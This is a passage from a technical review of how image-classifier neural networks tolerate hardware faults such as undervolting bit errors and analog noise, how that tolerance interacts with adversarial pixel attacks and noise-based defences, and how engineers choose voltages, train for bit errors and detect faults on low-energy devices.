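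Tung and colleagues suggest a way to use such measurements in a software test. Their fault injector divides a layer's output into blocks that match the spacing of the errors. It then replaces values with zero, infinity, "not a number" or other wrong values in the measured proportions, which differ by hardware unit and number format. The reported proportions come from permanent defects in one processor design, so a test of power supply fluctuations could use the same procedure but would need its own measurements.

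The simulation must also copy the device's number format exactly, because formats with nearly the same fault-free accuracy can respond very differently to bit errors. Stutz and colleagues compared ways of converting the same kind of network to 8 bits. Without bit errors, a common method gave 4.36% wrong answers, and a version with proper rounding and unsigned integers gave 4.32%. With 0.5% of the bits wrong, the error rates rose to 24.76% and 11.28%, respectively. Using a single scale for the entire network instead of one per layer raised the error rate to 90.71%.

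Finally, the tester should predict the results for chips and voltages not used in the calibration, then run the same network on those chips at those voltages. The comparison should cover average accuracy, changed answers, crashes and persistent errors. It should include higher voltages, because the classifier trained on one fixed error pattern got worse when some of those errors disappeared. At least some voltages must be low enough to cause wrong answers. Accuracy barely changed on the RTX 3090, so even a simulation with no faults would have predicted that result correctly.

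## How tolerance of faults and resistance to pixel attacks affect each other

A network that tolerates hardware faults doesn't necessarily resist pixel attacks, or vice versa. But the two abilities might tend to occur together, or training for one might damage the other. Some researchers have trained networks against pixel attacks and then added faults, while others have used hardware errors to make pixel attacks fail.

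### Adversarial training, then faults

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 10 passes through the ordinary images. They trained the adversarial version for five more passes on a mixture of ordinary images and PGD images with ε = 0.3. They imitated stuck-at-zero faults by setting a growing share of the weights, chosen at random, to zero. They also tested pruned versions, which they made by removing the smallest weights and then retraining.

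The table gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy in per cent, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs:

| Weights pruned | Ordinary images, no faults | Ordinary images, 40% faults | PGD images, no faults | PGD images, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35 ± 0.16 | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 91.17 ± 0.92 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
| 40% | 98.32 ± 0.15 | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 91.26 ± 1.27 | 81.07 ± 4.67 |
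| 80% | 98.33 ± 0.19 | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 89.59 ± 1.28 | 54.82 ± 17.83 |

The naturally trained network tolerated faults better than the one trained on attack images. Its accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a higher fault rate, and the gap between the two networks became noticeable beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel show this comparison only as a graph. The networks also differed in length of training, so the attack images may not account for the whole gap.

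Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that zeroed weights distort the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. Adversarial training moves this boundary away from the training images so that a small change to the pixels can't cross it, and the zeroed weights may push it back towards them. The results fit this idea loosely. At every pruning level, 40% faults widened the gap between accuracy on ordinary and PGD images by about 3 to 9 percentage points. But in the unpruned network, accuracy on ordinary images fell almost as much as accuracy under attack. They didn't measure where the boundary was.

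The spread between runs limits the claim further. A mean of 70.41% with a standard deviation of 31.10 could come from four networks that kept about 84% accuracy and one that fell to about 15%. With only five runs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 32% to 100%, so the apparent advantage of the network with 40% pruning could be chance. The experiment supports the claim that adversarial training reduced fault tolerance in this network, but gives little evidence of how much.

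These fault rates are also far higher than in the worst FPGA memory described earlier, which had about 0.06% of its bits wrong just before it crashed. The two training methods differed little until a far larger share of weights had failed. However, zeroing a weight is milder than many bit flips because it can't make the weight larger. Flips in the top bits might shift the result in either direction.

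### Why resistance to one change need not carry over

Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier result on fully connected networks from *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). Tsai, Hsu and colleagues trained four-layer networks on MNIST and attacked the input pixels and the weights together. An adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary one. Training against weight changes made a network only slightly more robust to pixel changes.

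Their mathematics suggests a reason. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs multiplied by its weights. The largest possible shift in the sum is

- ε × (sum of the sizes of the weights), if each input may change by ε;
- ε × (sum of the sizes of the inputs), if each weight may change by ε.

A neuron with 100 inputs of 1.0 and 100 weights of 0.01 computes a sum of 1.0. Changing each input by up to ε = 0.01 can shift the sum by only 0.01, but changing each weight by the same amount can shift it by 1.0. If the inputs are 0.01 and the weights are 1.0, the sum is the same, but input changes can shift it by 1.0 and weight changes by only 0.01. Adversarial training on pixels directly penalizes only sensitivity to input changes, so it could easily leave sensitivity to weight changes the same or make it worse.

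Fault tolerance and resistance to pixel attacks can conflict, but training can improve both. Later layers amplify errors from weight changes and pixel changes in proportion to the size of their own weights, so keeping those weights small helps with both. Tsai and colleagues added penalties to the training based on limits on this amplification. When they combined adversarial training with the penalty on sensitivity to weight changes, the best network scored about 24% higher on a combined measure of accuracy under both attacks than a network given adversarial training alone.

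These were worst-case weight changes chosen by an attack, whereas Dangarikar and Merkel's faults were random, so the two results agree in direction but don't confirm each other.

### Using errors to spoil an attack

An attacker tunes an adversarial image to one exact version of the network, so a few wrong values in the computation might spoil the attack without changing the label of an ordinary image. Majumdar and colleagues proposed two defences based on this idea. To correct an attack, the device runs the network at a voltage low enough to cause some errors and accepts the resulting label. To detect one, it processes each image at both nominal and low voltage and flags the image if the labels differ.

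They tried ten attacks or variants. Correction recovered the right label for an average of 50–55% of adversarial images. Detection caught an average of 90% of them on VGG16, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and 77% on DenseNet, which classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. These results come from simulated errors, but the researchers found that accuracy fell at similar rates in the simulation and on their FPGA board when they injected the same kinds of error into both.

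In one setting, the defence detected between 87% and 100% of each attack but accepted only 25.3% of ordinary images as legitimate, so the high detection rate meant little. To reduce these false alarms, Majumdar and colleagues briefly retrained each network with the voltage errors present, using less than 0.6% of the training images. At a setting that accepted about 93% of ordinary images, the retrained networks detected 85% of attacks on ImageNet and 81% on CIFAR-10. A simple software filter that smooths the image was about as effective, detecting 79% on ImageNet and 85% on CIFAR-10 while accepting about as many ordinary images.

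Even a 7% false alarm rate could be a problem where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the device would raise about 70 false alarms for each real attack. Detection also depended on the kind of attack. The retrained ImageNet network detected nearly all attacks that aimed for the least likely label, but only 70% of FGSM attacks, which can lead to any wrong label. It corrected 10% of the FGSM images.

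Islam and colleagues proposed a similar defence, voltage over-scaling, which lowers the voltage without slowing the clock. They measured multiplication errors on the Intel processor described earlier, then simulated the defence by injecting random errors into image classifiers. The table compares the accuracy of one classifier, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 100 classes, under two attacks. Carlini–Wagner uses the network's gradients to look for the smallest change to an image that gives a wrong label. HopSkipJump uses only the labels the network returns.

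| Simulated fault rate | Ordinary images | Carlini–Wagner (L2) | HopSkipJump (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 10.38% | 1.51% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.93% | 29.92% | 12.83% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 69.77% | 66.04% | 38.29% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 68.12% | 11.28% | 66.32% |
| 10⁻³ | 21.37% | 8.51% | 17.69% |

Each attack largely fails at a fault rate that leaves ordinary accuracy close to normal, but these rates differ by a factor of ten. Setting the rate at 10⁻⁴ stops HopSkipJump but gives almost no protection against Carlini–Wagner. At 10⁻⁵, an attacker could use HopSkipJump to reduce accuracy to 38%. When describing their results, Islam and colleagues report the best rate for each attack separately, which makes the defence look stronger than it would be at any single voltage setting.

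The loss of accuracy on ordinary images can also be larger than their summary suggests. They put it at 1.36% to 2.93%, depending on the network, but the rate that worked best against Carlini–Wagner lowered their small digit classifier's accuracy on these images from 98.7% to 85.26%.

*NANI* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary images by assigning neurons that tolerate noise to the parts of an FPGA that make more errors at low voltage. Wang, Wan and colleagues report correcting 74% of adversarial examples with a negligible loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

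### Undervolting only during training

Omidi and colleagues trained three image classifiers on a graphics processor at the lowest voltage at which training finished reliably, then ran them at nominal voltage to keep errors out of the finished networks. For comparison, they also trained each network at nominal voltage from the same starting weights. In every comparison, the network trained at the lower voltage kept more of its accuracy under PGD attacks, with both ordinary and adversarial training, though the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three.

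The researchers describe one step of undervolted training as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × (∇L(wₜ) + δₜ)

where w stands for the weights, η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and δₜ is the combined effect of all the voltage errors in that step. They suggest that this small, constant disturbance steers training towards weights that tolerate change, much as deliberately added noise can.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Training amplifies tiny differences, so two runs that differ only in a few low-order bits can end with different weights and somewhat different robustness. Omidi and colleagues mention no repeats with other starting weights, which would show how large this ordinary variation is, and no control run at nominal voltage with noise of the same size added in software. The results point in the same direction across networks, which supports their claim, but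 the size of the effect is uncertain.

The power savings need a similar caution. For the two networks trained at 0.806 V instead of 1.031 V, the square law gives

1 − (0.806 / 1.031)² = 38.9%

and the reported saving is 38.8%. For the third network, the law gives 34.1% and the reported figure is 33.9%. Omidi and colleagues describe no power meter or power readings, so they probably calculated the savings from the voltages. A measurement of the whole card would include leakage and the card's memory, and might well show a smaller reduction.

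### Can an attacker average the noise away?

The main objection to noisy defences is that they may only hide the gradient. Pixel changes that fool the network still exist, but an attacker who computes the gradient only once gets a misleading one. Omidi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can get round this by averaging the gradient over many noisy runs, a method called expectation over transformation.

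Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss with a true slope of 0.1, and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement gives the right sign only 54% of the time, so each PGD step is little better than random. If the attacker averages 400 measurements, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.05 and the sign is right about 98% of the time. The attack then takes 400 times as much computation, but that may not matter to an attacker who prepares the image in advance on a fast computer.

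Some of Islam and colleagues' results look like hidden gradients. They found that attackers who knew the weights were often less successful than attackers who saw only the labels, which they called counter-intuitive. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them and run the label-only attack, so the extra knowledge can't make the attacker weaker. The gradient attacks were probably not the strongest available. Islam and colleagues suggest that random errors disturb the gradient at every step. Averaging would reduce this disturbance, but they report no attack that averages.

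Averaging over repeated runs works less directly when the errors are fixed in each chip, because an attacker's runs on his own device reveal nothing about the weak circuits in someone else's. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with two attackers who knew about the defence. One added random noise to the network while building the attack, and the other built it on a simulated device with a different pattern of errors. The defence still detected 81–90% of the attackers' images at error rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, and 98–100% at 1% and 2%.

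This reply is useful but incomplete. The researchers didn't test an attacker who had the victim's own device, or one who looked for a single image that worked across many simulated chips. At an error rate of 2%, the defence also rejected about a fifth of ordinary images.

The averaging objection doesn't apply to undervolted training, because the finished network makes no random errors. Its gradients could still be uninformative for other reasons, and Omidi and colleagues used only PGD, which relies on gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a simple way to check this.

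### Analog arrays and attackers who know the hardware

The most thorough tests of informed attackers come from analog memory arrays. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated such arrays. Their errors came from unwanted resistance in the wires and devices. One attacker assumed that the network ran on exact digital hardware, and the other used an array that matched the victim's. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the least exact of their three arrays:

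| Attack | Digital hardware | Analog, attacker unaware | Analog, attacker has matching array |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the weights, ε = 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| PGD with the weights, ε = 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| PGD through substitute models, ε = 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker had the right hardware. At ε = 1/255, the gain over digital hardware shrank from 35 percentage points to 9. The 9-point gain may overstate the protection, because the attacker calculated gradients as if the array's multiplications were exact. In the last row, the attacker trained substitute models on the array's outputs, and the analog network was much less accurate than the digital one.

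Knowledge of the hardware helps an attacker only if it is accurate, though. When Roy and colleagues had the attacker use the wrong array to attack a more exact one, the network's accuracy was 43.45%, compared with 17.56% when the attacker ignored the analog hardware. Keeping its circuits secret therefore gives a manufacturer some protection, at least until an attacker buys one of the devices.

In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested a real chip that stores weights in phase-change memory. They counted only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly, so the chip's ordinary mistakes didn't inflate the attack success rate. They used PGD, Square (a random search) and OnePixel (which changes very small parts of the image). When the attack images were generated using a software model of the chip, the real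 chip resisted all three attacks better than the digital versions of the network did. Square and OnePixel need no gradients, so a hidden gradient can't explain the chip's resistance to them.

They then gave the attacker full access to the chip. The attacker recorded the inputs and outputs of each layer, used them to estimate the stored weights, and calculated gradients from the estimates. These attacks worked better than those from the software model, but less well than comparable attacks on a digital accelerator. Fitting the weights to many measurements removes some of the noise. An attacker who also averaged the gradient over repeated runs might do better, but Lammie and colleagues don't describe doing this.

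Their simulations also compared different kinds of noise, each strong enough to lower ordinary accuracy by 5%. Noise in the array's output protected the network better than noise in the weights. Noise drawn once, when the weights were written, protected it about as well as noise redrawn during use, which suggests that the protection doesn't come only from unpredictability between runs. The protection came with a loss of accuracy on ordinary images, where the chip scored 84.31%, about 4 points below the floating-point network.

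### Fault type, size and stage

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different effects. Dangarikar and Merkel tested how adversarial training affects fault tolerance, while the voltage and analog studies tested how errors affect an attack. Adversarial training could make a network less tolerant of faults, and a few errors could still help that network resist an attack.

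The size of the errors explains much of the rest. Errors help during inference only if they are large enough to disrupt the attack but small enough that the network still classifies ordinary images correctly. Losing 40% of the weights far exceeds that range, as did a fault rate of 10⁻³ for the ResNet-18. The errors on Omidi and colleagues' graphics processor hardly changed a trained network's answers, so they would probably do little against an attack during inference. Any benefit had to build up over many training steps.

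How an attacker can work around a fault depends on whether the fault changes between runs. Weights stuck at zero stay the same for every image, so an attacker with access to the device can attack the damaged network as if it were a new one. If timing errors change from run to run, the attacker has to average over multiple runs.

The stage at which faults are introduced matters because a network can adapt to errors present during training. At an error rate of 2%, Majumdar and colleagues' ImageNet classifier accepted almost no ordinary images before retraining and 80% afterwards. Dangarikar and Merkel trained their networks without faults. Training on PGD images with stuck weights might remove much of the conflict they found between fault tolerance and resistance to pixel attacks, as Tsai and colleagues' penalties did for worst-case weight changes, but none of these studies tried it.

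Researchers would have to test many networks on both to find out whether one score predicts the other. Dangarikar and Merkel ran both tests at only five pruning levels. Without faults, all five scored between 89.6% and 92.3% under PGD. With 40% of weights stuck at zero, accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 70% to 94% across the five levels. Some of that range is chance, but the PGD scores did not indicate that accuracy could fall so far.

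## Using the tests on devices with little energy

Fault-injection tests can help an engineer decide how far to lower a chip's supply voltage. The engineer needs to know four things: the memory's bit error rate at each voltage, the network's accuracy at each bit error rate, the energy used at each voltage, and the largest loss of accuracy the device can tolerate.

### Choosing a voltage

Suppose a camera sorts CIFAR-10 photographs with a network of 5.5 million 8-bit weights, which it keeps in SRAM. Without bit errors it gets 4.32% of them wrong, and its maker will accept a rise of 2.5 percentage points, to 6.82%. Stutz and colleagues tested a network of this size with three levels of protection. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers at each bit error rate:

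| Protection | No errors | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation | 4.32 | 5.54 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| The same, plus weight clipping | 4.96 | 5.39 | 6.21 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| The same, plus training on bit errors | 4.62 | 5.02 | 5.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |

With robust quantisation alone, the camera stays within its limit at a bit error rate of 0.1% but not at 0.5%. Weight clipping makes 0.5% acceptable, and training on bit errors makes 1% acceptable.

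The next step is to convert the bit error rate into a voltage. *NeuralFuse* (Sun, Hsiung and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the 14-nanometre memory described earlier runs at 0.83 times Vmin, the lowest voltage without errors, 1% of bits are wrong. Each memory access then uses about 30% less energy, close to the 31% predicted by the square law. If the camera's memory has a Vmin of 0.60 V, it could therefore run at about 0.50 V.

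The 6.36% error rate is an average over 50 random error patterns, with a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points. A chip two standard deviations worse than average would have an error rate of 6.76%, which is only just acceptable.

The chip also has to keep working at the chosen voltage. The lowest safe voltage (Vmin) for the memory of the VC707 board was 0.59 V. Running it at 0.83 times Vmin would mean 0.49 V, but the board crashed below 0.54 V. Because dynamic energy scales with the square of the voltage, lowering the memory from its nominal 1.00 V to 0.59 V saves 65% of that energy without causing errors. Going from there to 0.54 V saves only 16% of what is left. An engineer should therefore remove the unused safety margin before considering a voltage that causes errors.

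The 30% saving applies only to memory accesses. If reading weights takes 40% of the energy of an inference, the camera saves 12% of the energy of each inference, and a smaller share of its total energy once the image sensor and radio are included.

The example also assumes that only the weights contain errors. When Stutz and colleagues instead flipped 0.5% of the bits in the input images, the network in the last row got 22.40% wrong. When they flipped the same share in the activations, it got 19.83% wrong. Training on errors in all three places reduced these figures to 13.80% and 13.51%, but the network then got 9.16% wrong even without bit errors, which is over the camera's limit. The low voltage is therefore suitable only for the weight memory, and the images and activations need a separate, safer supply.

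The engineer also can't rely on an accuracy curve measured on an easier task. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, a bit error rate of 0.001% raised the error of a conventionally quantised network by more than 7 percentage points.

### Training a network to tolerate bit errors

Stutz and colleagues protect the network in three stages. The first, robust quantisation, changes how the weights become integers. Without bit errors, the four versions below are about equally accurate. The percentages are wrong answers at a bit error rate of 0.5%:

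1. Give each layer its own range of values, so that one layer with large weights doesn't enlarge the errors in all the others (24.76%).
2. Fit the range to the layer's smallest and largest weights, instead of making it symmetric around zero. This alone makes matters worse (40.78%).
3. Store the results as unsigned integers (17.00%). Stutz and colleagues explain that with a lopsided range, the sign bit no longer shows the sign of the weight.
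4. Round to the nearest integer instead of cutting off the fraction (11.28%).

Rounding matters even more with 4-bit weights. In a network that also used weight clipping, it reduced wrong answers from 90.36% to 7.71%.

The second stage, weight clipping, keeps every weight within a range such as −0.1 to 0.1 throughout training by resetting any weight that passes a limit to that limit. Clipping helps because training rewards confident answers, which need large scores, and a network with small weights can produce large scores only by using many of them. Shrinking the weights without this adaptation wouldn't help, because the quantisation range would shrink with them and a bit flip would do the same relative damage.

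Suppose a neuron's inputs are all 1 and their weighted sum must be 1.0. If the neuron uses one weight of 1.0, stored with a range of −1 to 1, flipping that weight's top bit changes the sum by about 1.0. If it uses ten weights of 0.1, stored with a range of −0.1 to 0.1, flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum by about 0.1.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. If the pressure to be confident spreads the work over many weights, weakening that pressure should make the network less robust to bit errors. At a bit error rate of 1%, wrong answers did rise, from 13.08% to 29.40%. Setting the clipping limit too low can also reduce accuracy. With a limit of 0.025 for all layers, the network could no longer reach high confidence and gave wrong answers 7.10% of the time even without bit errors.

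The third stage is random bit error training. Each training step works like this:

1. Clip the weights and convert them to integers.
2. Run a batch of images through the intact network and calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, run the same images again and calculate a second gradient.
4. Update the original floating-point weights, which contain no bit errors, using both gradients.

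At p = 1%, a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights gets about 440,000 bit flips in each training step. The flips are new every time, so the network can't learn to compensate for any one pattern, and the protection also carried over to the measured chips described earlier. Stutz and colleagues introduce flips only after the network has begun to learn, because starting them earlier can prevent it from learning at all. Running every batch twice roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but the finished network needs no extra computation.

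At a bit error rate of 1%, clipping reduces wrong answers from 32.05% to 7.04%, and adding training on bit errors reduces them only slightly further, to 6.36%. A team that can't run the longer training could use clipping alone and run the device at a slightly higher voltage.

Stutz and colleagues report energy savings of roughly 20% for 8-bit weights, with a loss of at most 0.8 points of CIFAR-10 accuracy, and 30% for 4-bit weights, with a loss of at most 2 points. The difference depends mainly on how much accuracy one is willing to give up, since the 8-bit network also saves 30% at a bit error rate of 1%, where its classification error is 2.04 points higher than that of the robustly quantised network without bit errors. These savings are in addition to any from the smaller number format.

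### Training with more noise than the device will have

It seems natural to train at the error rate expected in use. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, found that a higher level can work better. They studied analog chips, so they added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 instead of flipping bits, and scaled the noise to the largest weights. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with two levels of noise during use:

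| Noise during training | Accuracy at noise 0.05 | Accuracy at noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| Same as in use | 70.43% | 59.39% |
| Best constant level, above that in use | 71.04% | 61.36% |
| Rising gradually during training | 72.43% | 65.27% |

Training with noise matters more than adding extra noise. At 0.05, extra noise gains only 0.6 points over matched noise, which is less than the variation between noise samples. Raising the noise gradually helps more clearly at 0.07. Jacobson and colleagues explain that strong noise early in training flattens the gradient, so the network makes little progress when its weights should be changing fastest.

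Sharpness-aware minimisation did better than training with random noise when the noise during use was weak. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. With noise of 0.02 during use, it reached 79.49% accuracy, compared with 78.26% for the best training with random noise. It did worse than training with random noise at 0.05 and 0.07, so the better method depends on the hardware. In simulations of two analog memory technologies, training with random noise was better for the one with large errors, raising accuracy from 65.61% to 74.33%, and sharpness-aware minimisation was better for the one with small errors.

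Digital bit flips show a similar but weaker pattern. When tested at a bit error rate of 0.5%, Stutz and colleagues' network got 5.62% wrong after training at 1%, and 5.80% wrong after training at 0.1%. When tested at 0.1%, the network trained at 0.1% did better, but by a negligible 0.04 points. An engineer who isn't sure of the error rate should probably train for the higher estimate.

### When the model can't be changed

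Sometimes the weights are fixed, for instance because a supplier delivers the network inside a chip. NeuralFuse puts a small second network in front of the fixed one. This network looks at each image x and calculates a change G(x), and the fixed model receives

F(x) = clip(x + G(x))

where "clip" keeps the pixels within their normal range. It is a kind of pixel attack in reverse, because the change helps the model give the right answer despite errors in its weights.

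To train the small network, Sun, Hsiung and colleagues pass each altered image through the intact model and through ten copies with random bit flips. They calculate the loss for each, give the copies' losses more weight than the intact model's, and adjust only the small network. The alteration has to depend on the image. When the researchers added the same pattern to every image, accuracy at a bit error rate of 1% stayed at about 38%.

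They tried several designs of the small network. These are the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of its weight bits wrong:

| Added network | Accuracy | Energy saved on weight memory | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% ± 12.4 | about 30% | none |
| ConvS (small) | 59.5% ± 11 | 29.1% | 2.02 ms |
| UNetL (large) | 84.6% ± 0.8 | 24.0% | 4.85 ms |
| ConvL (large) | 87.8% ± 1.7 | 19.0% | 3.53 ms |

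At normal voltage, the model scores 92.6% by itself and 89.8% with ConvL, so ConvL lowers the score by 2.8 points when there are no errors to correct. Inference takes 5.84 ms without ConvL and 60% longer with it. The energy figures cover only reading weights, not the extra leakage during the longer inference.

The added network runs at full voltage so that it makes no errors. It therefore saves energy only if it uses less than about 30% as much as the main model. For a VGG11, which needs 153.5 million multiply-and-add operations per image, ConvL adds 80.5 million, or 52%. Based on these counts, the researchers estimate that the combination uses 21.8% more energy than the unprotected model at normal voltage. Their estimate from memory accesses gives a saving of 6.6%. Because one estimate gives an increase and the other a saving, only a measurement on the device can show whether the combination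 is worthwhile.

The results also vary between models. ConvL raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 26.1% to only 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 22 points over ten error patterns, so some chips would be close to useless. Training the small network also requires gradients from the fixed model. Without them, the engineer has to train on a substitute model, and a ConvL trained on a VGG19 raised the ResNet18 to only 62.6%. Where retraining is possible, it looks like the better choice, since it adds no overhead to inference.

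### Dividing a network among processors

Some devices can assign each layer of a network to one of several processors. *RAPID-DNN*, by Debnath and colleagues, adds fault tolerance to the usual goals of speed and low energy. It first injects faults into one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how much accuracy falls. An evolutionary search then generates many assignments of layers to processors, scores each for time, energy and accuracy under faults, and repeatedly recombines the best ones. In the tests, which used two simulated accelerators, the search moved only one or two of the most sensitive layers.

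When 10% of the weights or activations each had one flipped bit, the new assignments raised average accuracy across five image classifiers from 47.49% to 57.30%, a gain of 9.81 points. They took 2.38% more time and 3.34% more energy. With faults in 1% of the weights or activations, the gain was only 0.48 to 1.26 points. For 16-bit numbers, these fault rates correspond to bit error rates of about 0.6% and 0.06%. The worst FPGA memory reached roughly the lower bit error rate just before it crashed.

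The averages don't show how much the results differ between networks. At the 10% rate, ResNet18 went from 63.98% to 79.70%, which could make it usable. AlexNet went from 13.54% to 17.15%, which is still too low to be usable.

It is also unclear why moving a layer to the other processor should help. Debnath and colleagues describe a fault injector that applies the same fault probability to every layer, whichever processor runs it, and both processors use the same number format. Moving a layer would make more sense if one processor made more errors than the other. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the method, allows for this by injecting faults only into layers on a chosen accelerator. It reports up to 27.7% better fault tolerance, but its bit flips affected only the lowest four of 16 bits. In the later tests at the 10% rate, such flips had almost no effect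 on accuracy. Engineers should measure each processor's error rate before using either method.

### Devices without a battery

Some sensors have no battery and run on energy harvested from light, radio waves or vibration. A capacitor stores the energy. The device runs until the capacitor's voltage gets too low, then shuts down until the capacitor recharges. A single inference may need many such cycles.

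The energy available in one cycle is

E = ½ × C × (V₁² − V₂²)

where C is the capacitance, V₁ is the voltage at which the device starts and V₂ the voltage at which it stops. A capacitor of 100 microfarads that runs down from 3.0 to 2.0 V supplies 0.25 millijoules. If an inference takes 5 millijoules, the device needs at least 20 cycles. With a harvester that supplies 0.5 milliwatts, each recharge takes half a second, so the answer takes about 10 seconds, even if the computation itself needs only a fraction of a second.

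A device that loses power while saving its progress may later resume from an incomplete copy. A bit-flip test won't find this kind of error. Suppose the program keeps a running total and a counter in permanent memory. It adds a product of 1,024 to a total of 5,376 and saves the result, 6,400. If the power fails before the program updates the counter, the counter won't reflect the addition, so the program will add the same product again after the restart and get 7,424. No bit has flipped, and the saved total and counter are each plausible on their own.

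A program can prevent this by writing the new total and counter to a second location and then marking that location as current with a single write. If the power fails before the mark changes, the program resumes from the old total and counter and repeats the addition correctly.

A useful test for such a device replays a power trace, a recording of how much power a real harvester supplied over time. Every version of the program then faces the same interruptions, which wouldn't be true if each ran under whatever light happened to be available. The tester can check three things:

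- **Restart:** The final scores should match those of an uninterrupted run exactly, because repeating integer arithmetic correctly gives identical results. Checking only the top label could miss a duplicated addition. Since a recorded trace may never cut the power at the worst moment, the tester should also cut it deliberately before and after each write in a save.
- **Completion:** If the work between two saves needs 0.4 millijoules and the capacitor supplies 0.25, the device will repeat that piece of work forever. Saving more often solves this but uses energy for the extra writes.
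- **Delay:** The clock has to keep running while the device is off. An answer about a person at the door is of little use after the person has left.

Accuracy alone can therefore favour the wrong network. Suppose a large network is right 94% of the time but finishes only 60% of its inferences before the deadline, while a smaller one is right 90% of the time and finishes 95%. If each network is as accurate on the inferences it finishes as it is overall, the large network gives a correct answer in time for 56% of the images and the smaller one for 86%. Inputs that use unusually large amounts of energy, such as sponge examples, would lower both figures. The ranking can reverse in brighter light, when both networks finish nearly all their inferences, so the traces should cover the conditions in which the device will work.

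### Detecting errors while the device runs

The tests above estimate how often a device will be wrong, but they don't detect errors as they happen. The device could run every inference twice and compare the answers, but this roughly doubles the energy used and misses errors in stored weights.

*Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) detects faults from the chip's own supply voltage instead. A fault changes which circuits switch during an inference, and this slightly changes the pattern of voltage dips. A sensor measures these dips by how much they delay a signal on the chip. The detector divides the measurements from each inference into short windows and compares the sum of each window with a learned threshold. It then combines the results into a score and reports a fault if the score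 is too high.

One inference is often not enough to tell whether a fault is present. In an example from Meyers and colleagues, the detector catches 95% of faults but also raises a false alarm in 36% of fault-free inferences. Requiring alarms in at least nine of 11 inferences would reduce false alarms to about 0.3% and still catch about 98% of lasting faults, if the inferences are independent. The detector would then usually miss a fault that affects only one inference.

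The researchers tested three networks with 1-bit weights on two FPGA boards. They flipped between 1% and 10% of the weights, or forced the outputs of some neurons to a fixed value. At 30 images per second, the detector needed one second to find flips in 1% of the weights of a convolutional digit classifier, and 0.23 seconds when 10% were flipped. It couldn't find the 1% faults in a traffic-sign classifier within an acceptable time, but those faults reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

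The detector took up about 0.1% of the smaller board's logic. The four sensors in the experiment took up another 3.9%, though Meyers and colleagues say that one is enough. They don't report how much energy the detector or sensors use, so the effect on battery life is unknown. The sensors take 100 million readings per second, and the energy this uses may matter on a very low-power device.

The time to detection also depends on how often the device runs the network. At 30 images per second, 30 inferences take one second. A sensor that classifies one image an hour would need 30 hours to run as many, or would have to use the energy of 30 inferences on a self-test.

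The experiments injected faults into the networks without deliberately disturbing the power supply. On a device with an unstable supply, the voltage may vary for reasons unrelated to a fault, and the detector would have to distinguish these variations from faults. The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Reloading the weights repairs a bit flipped by a particle strike, but if the memory's voltage is too low, the same weak cells will keep corrupting the weights until the device raises the voltage.
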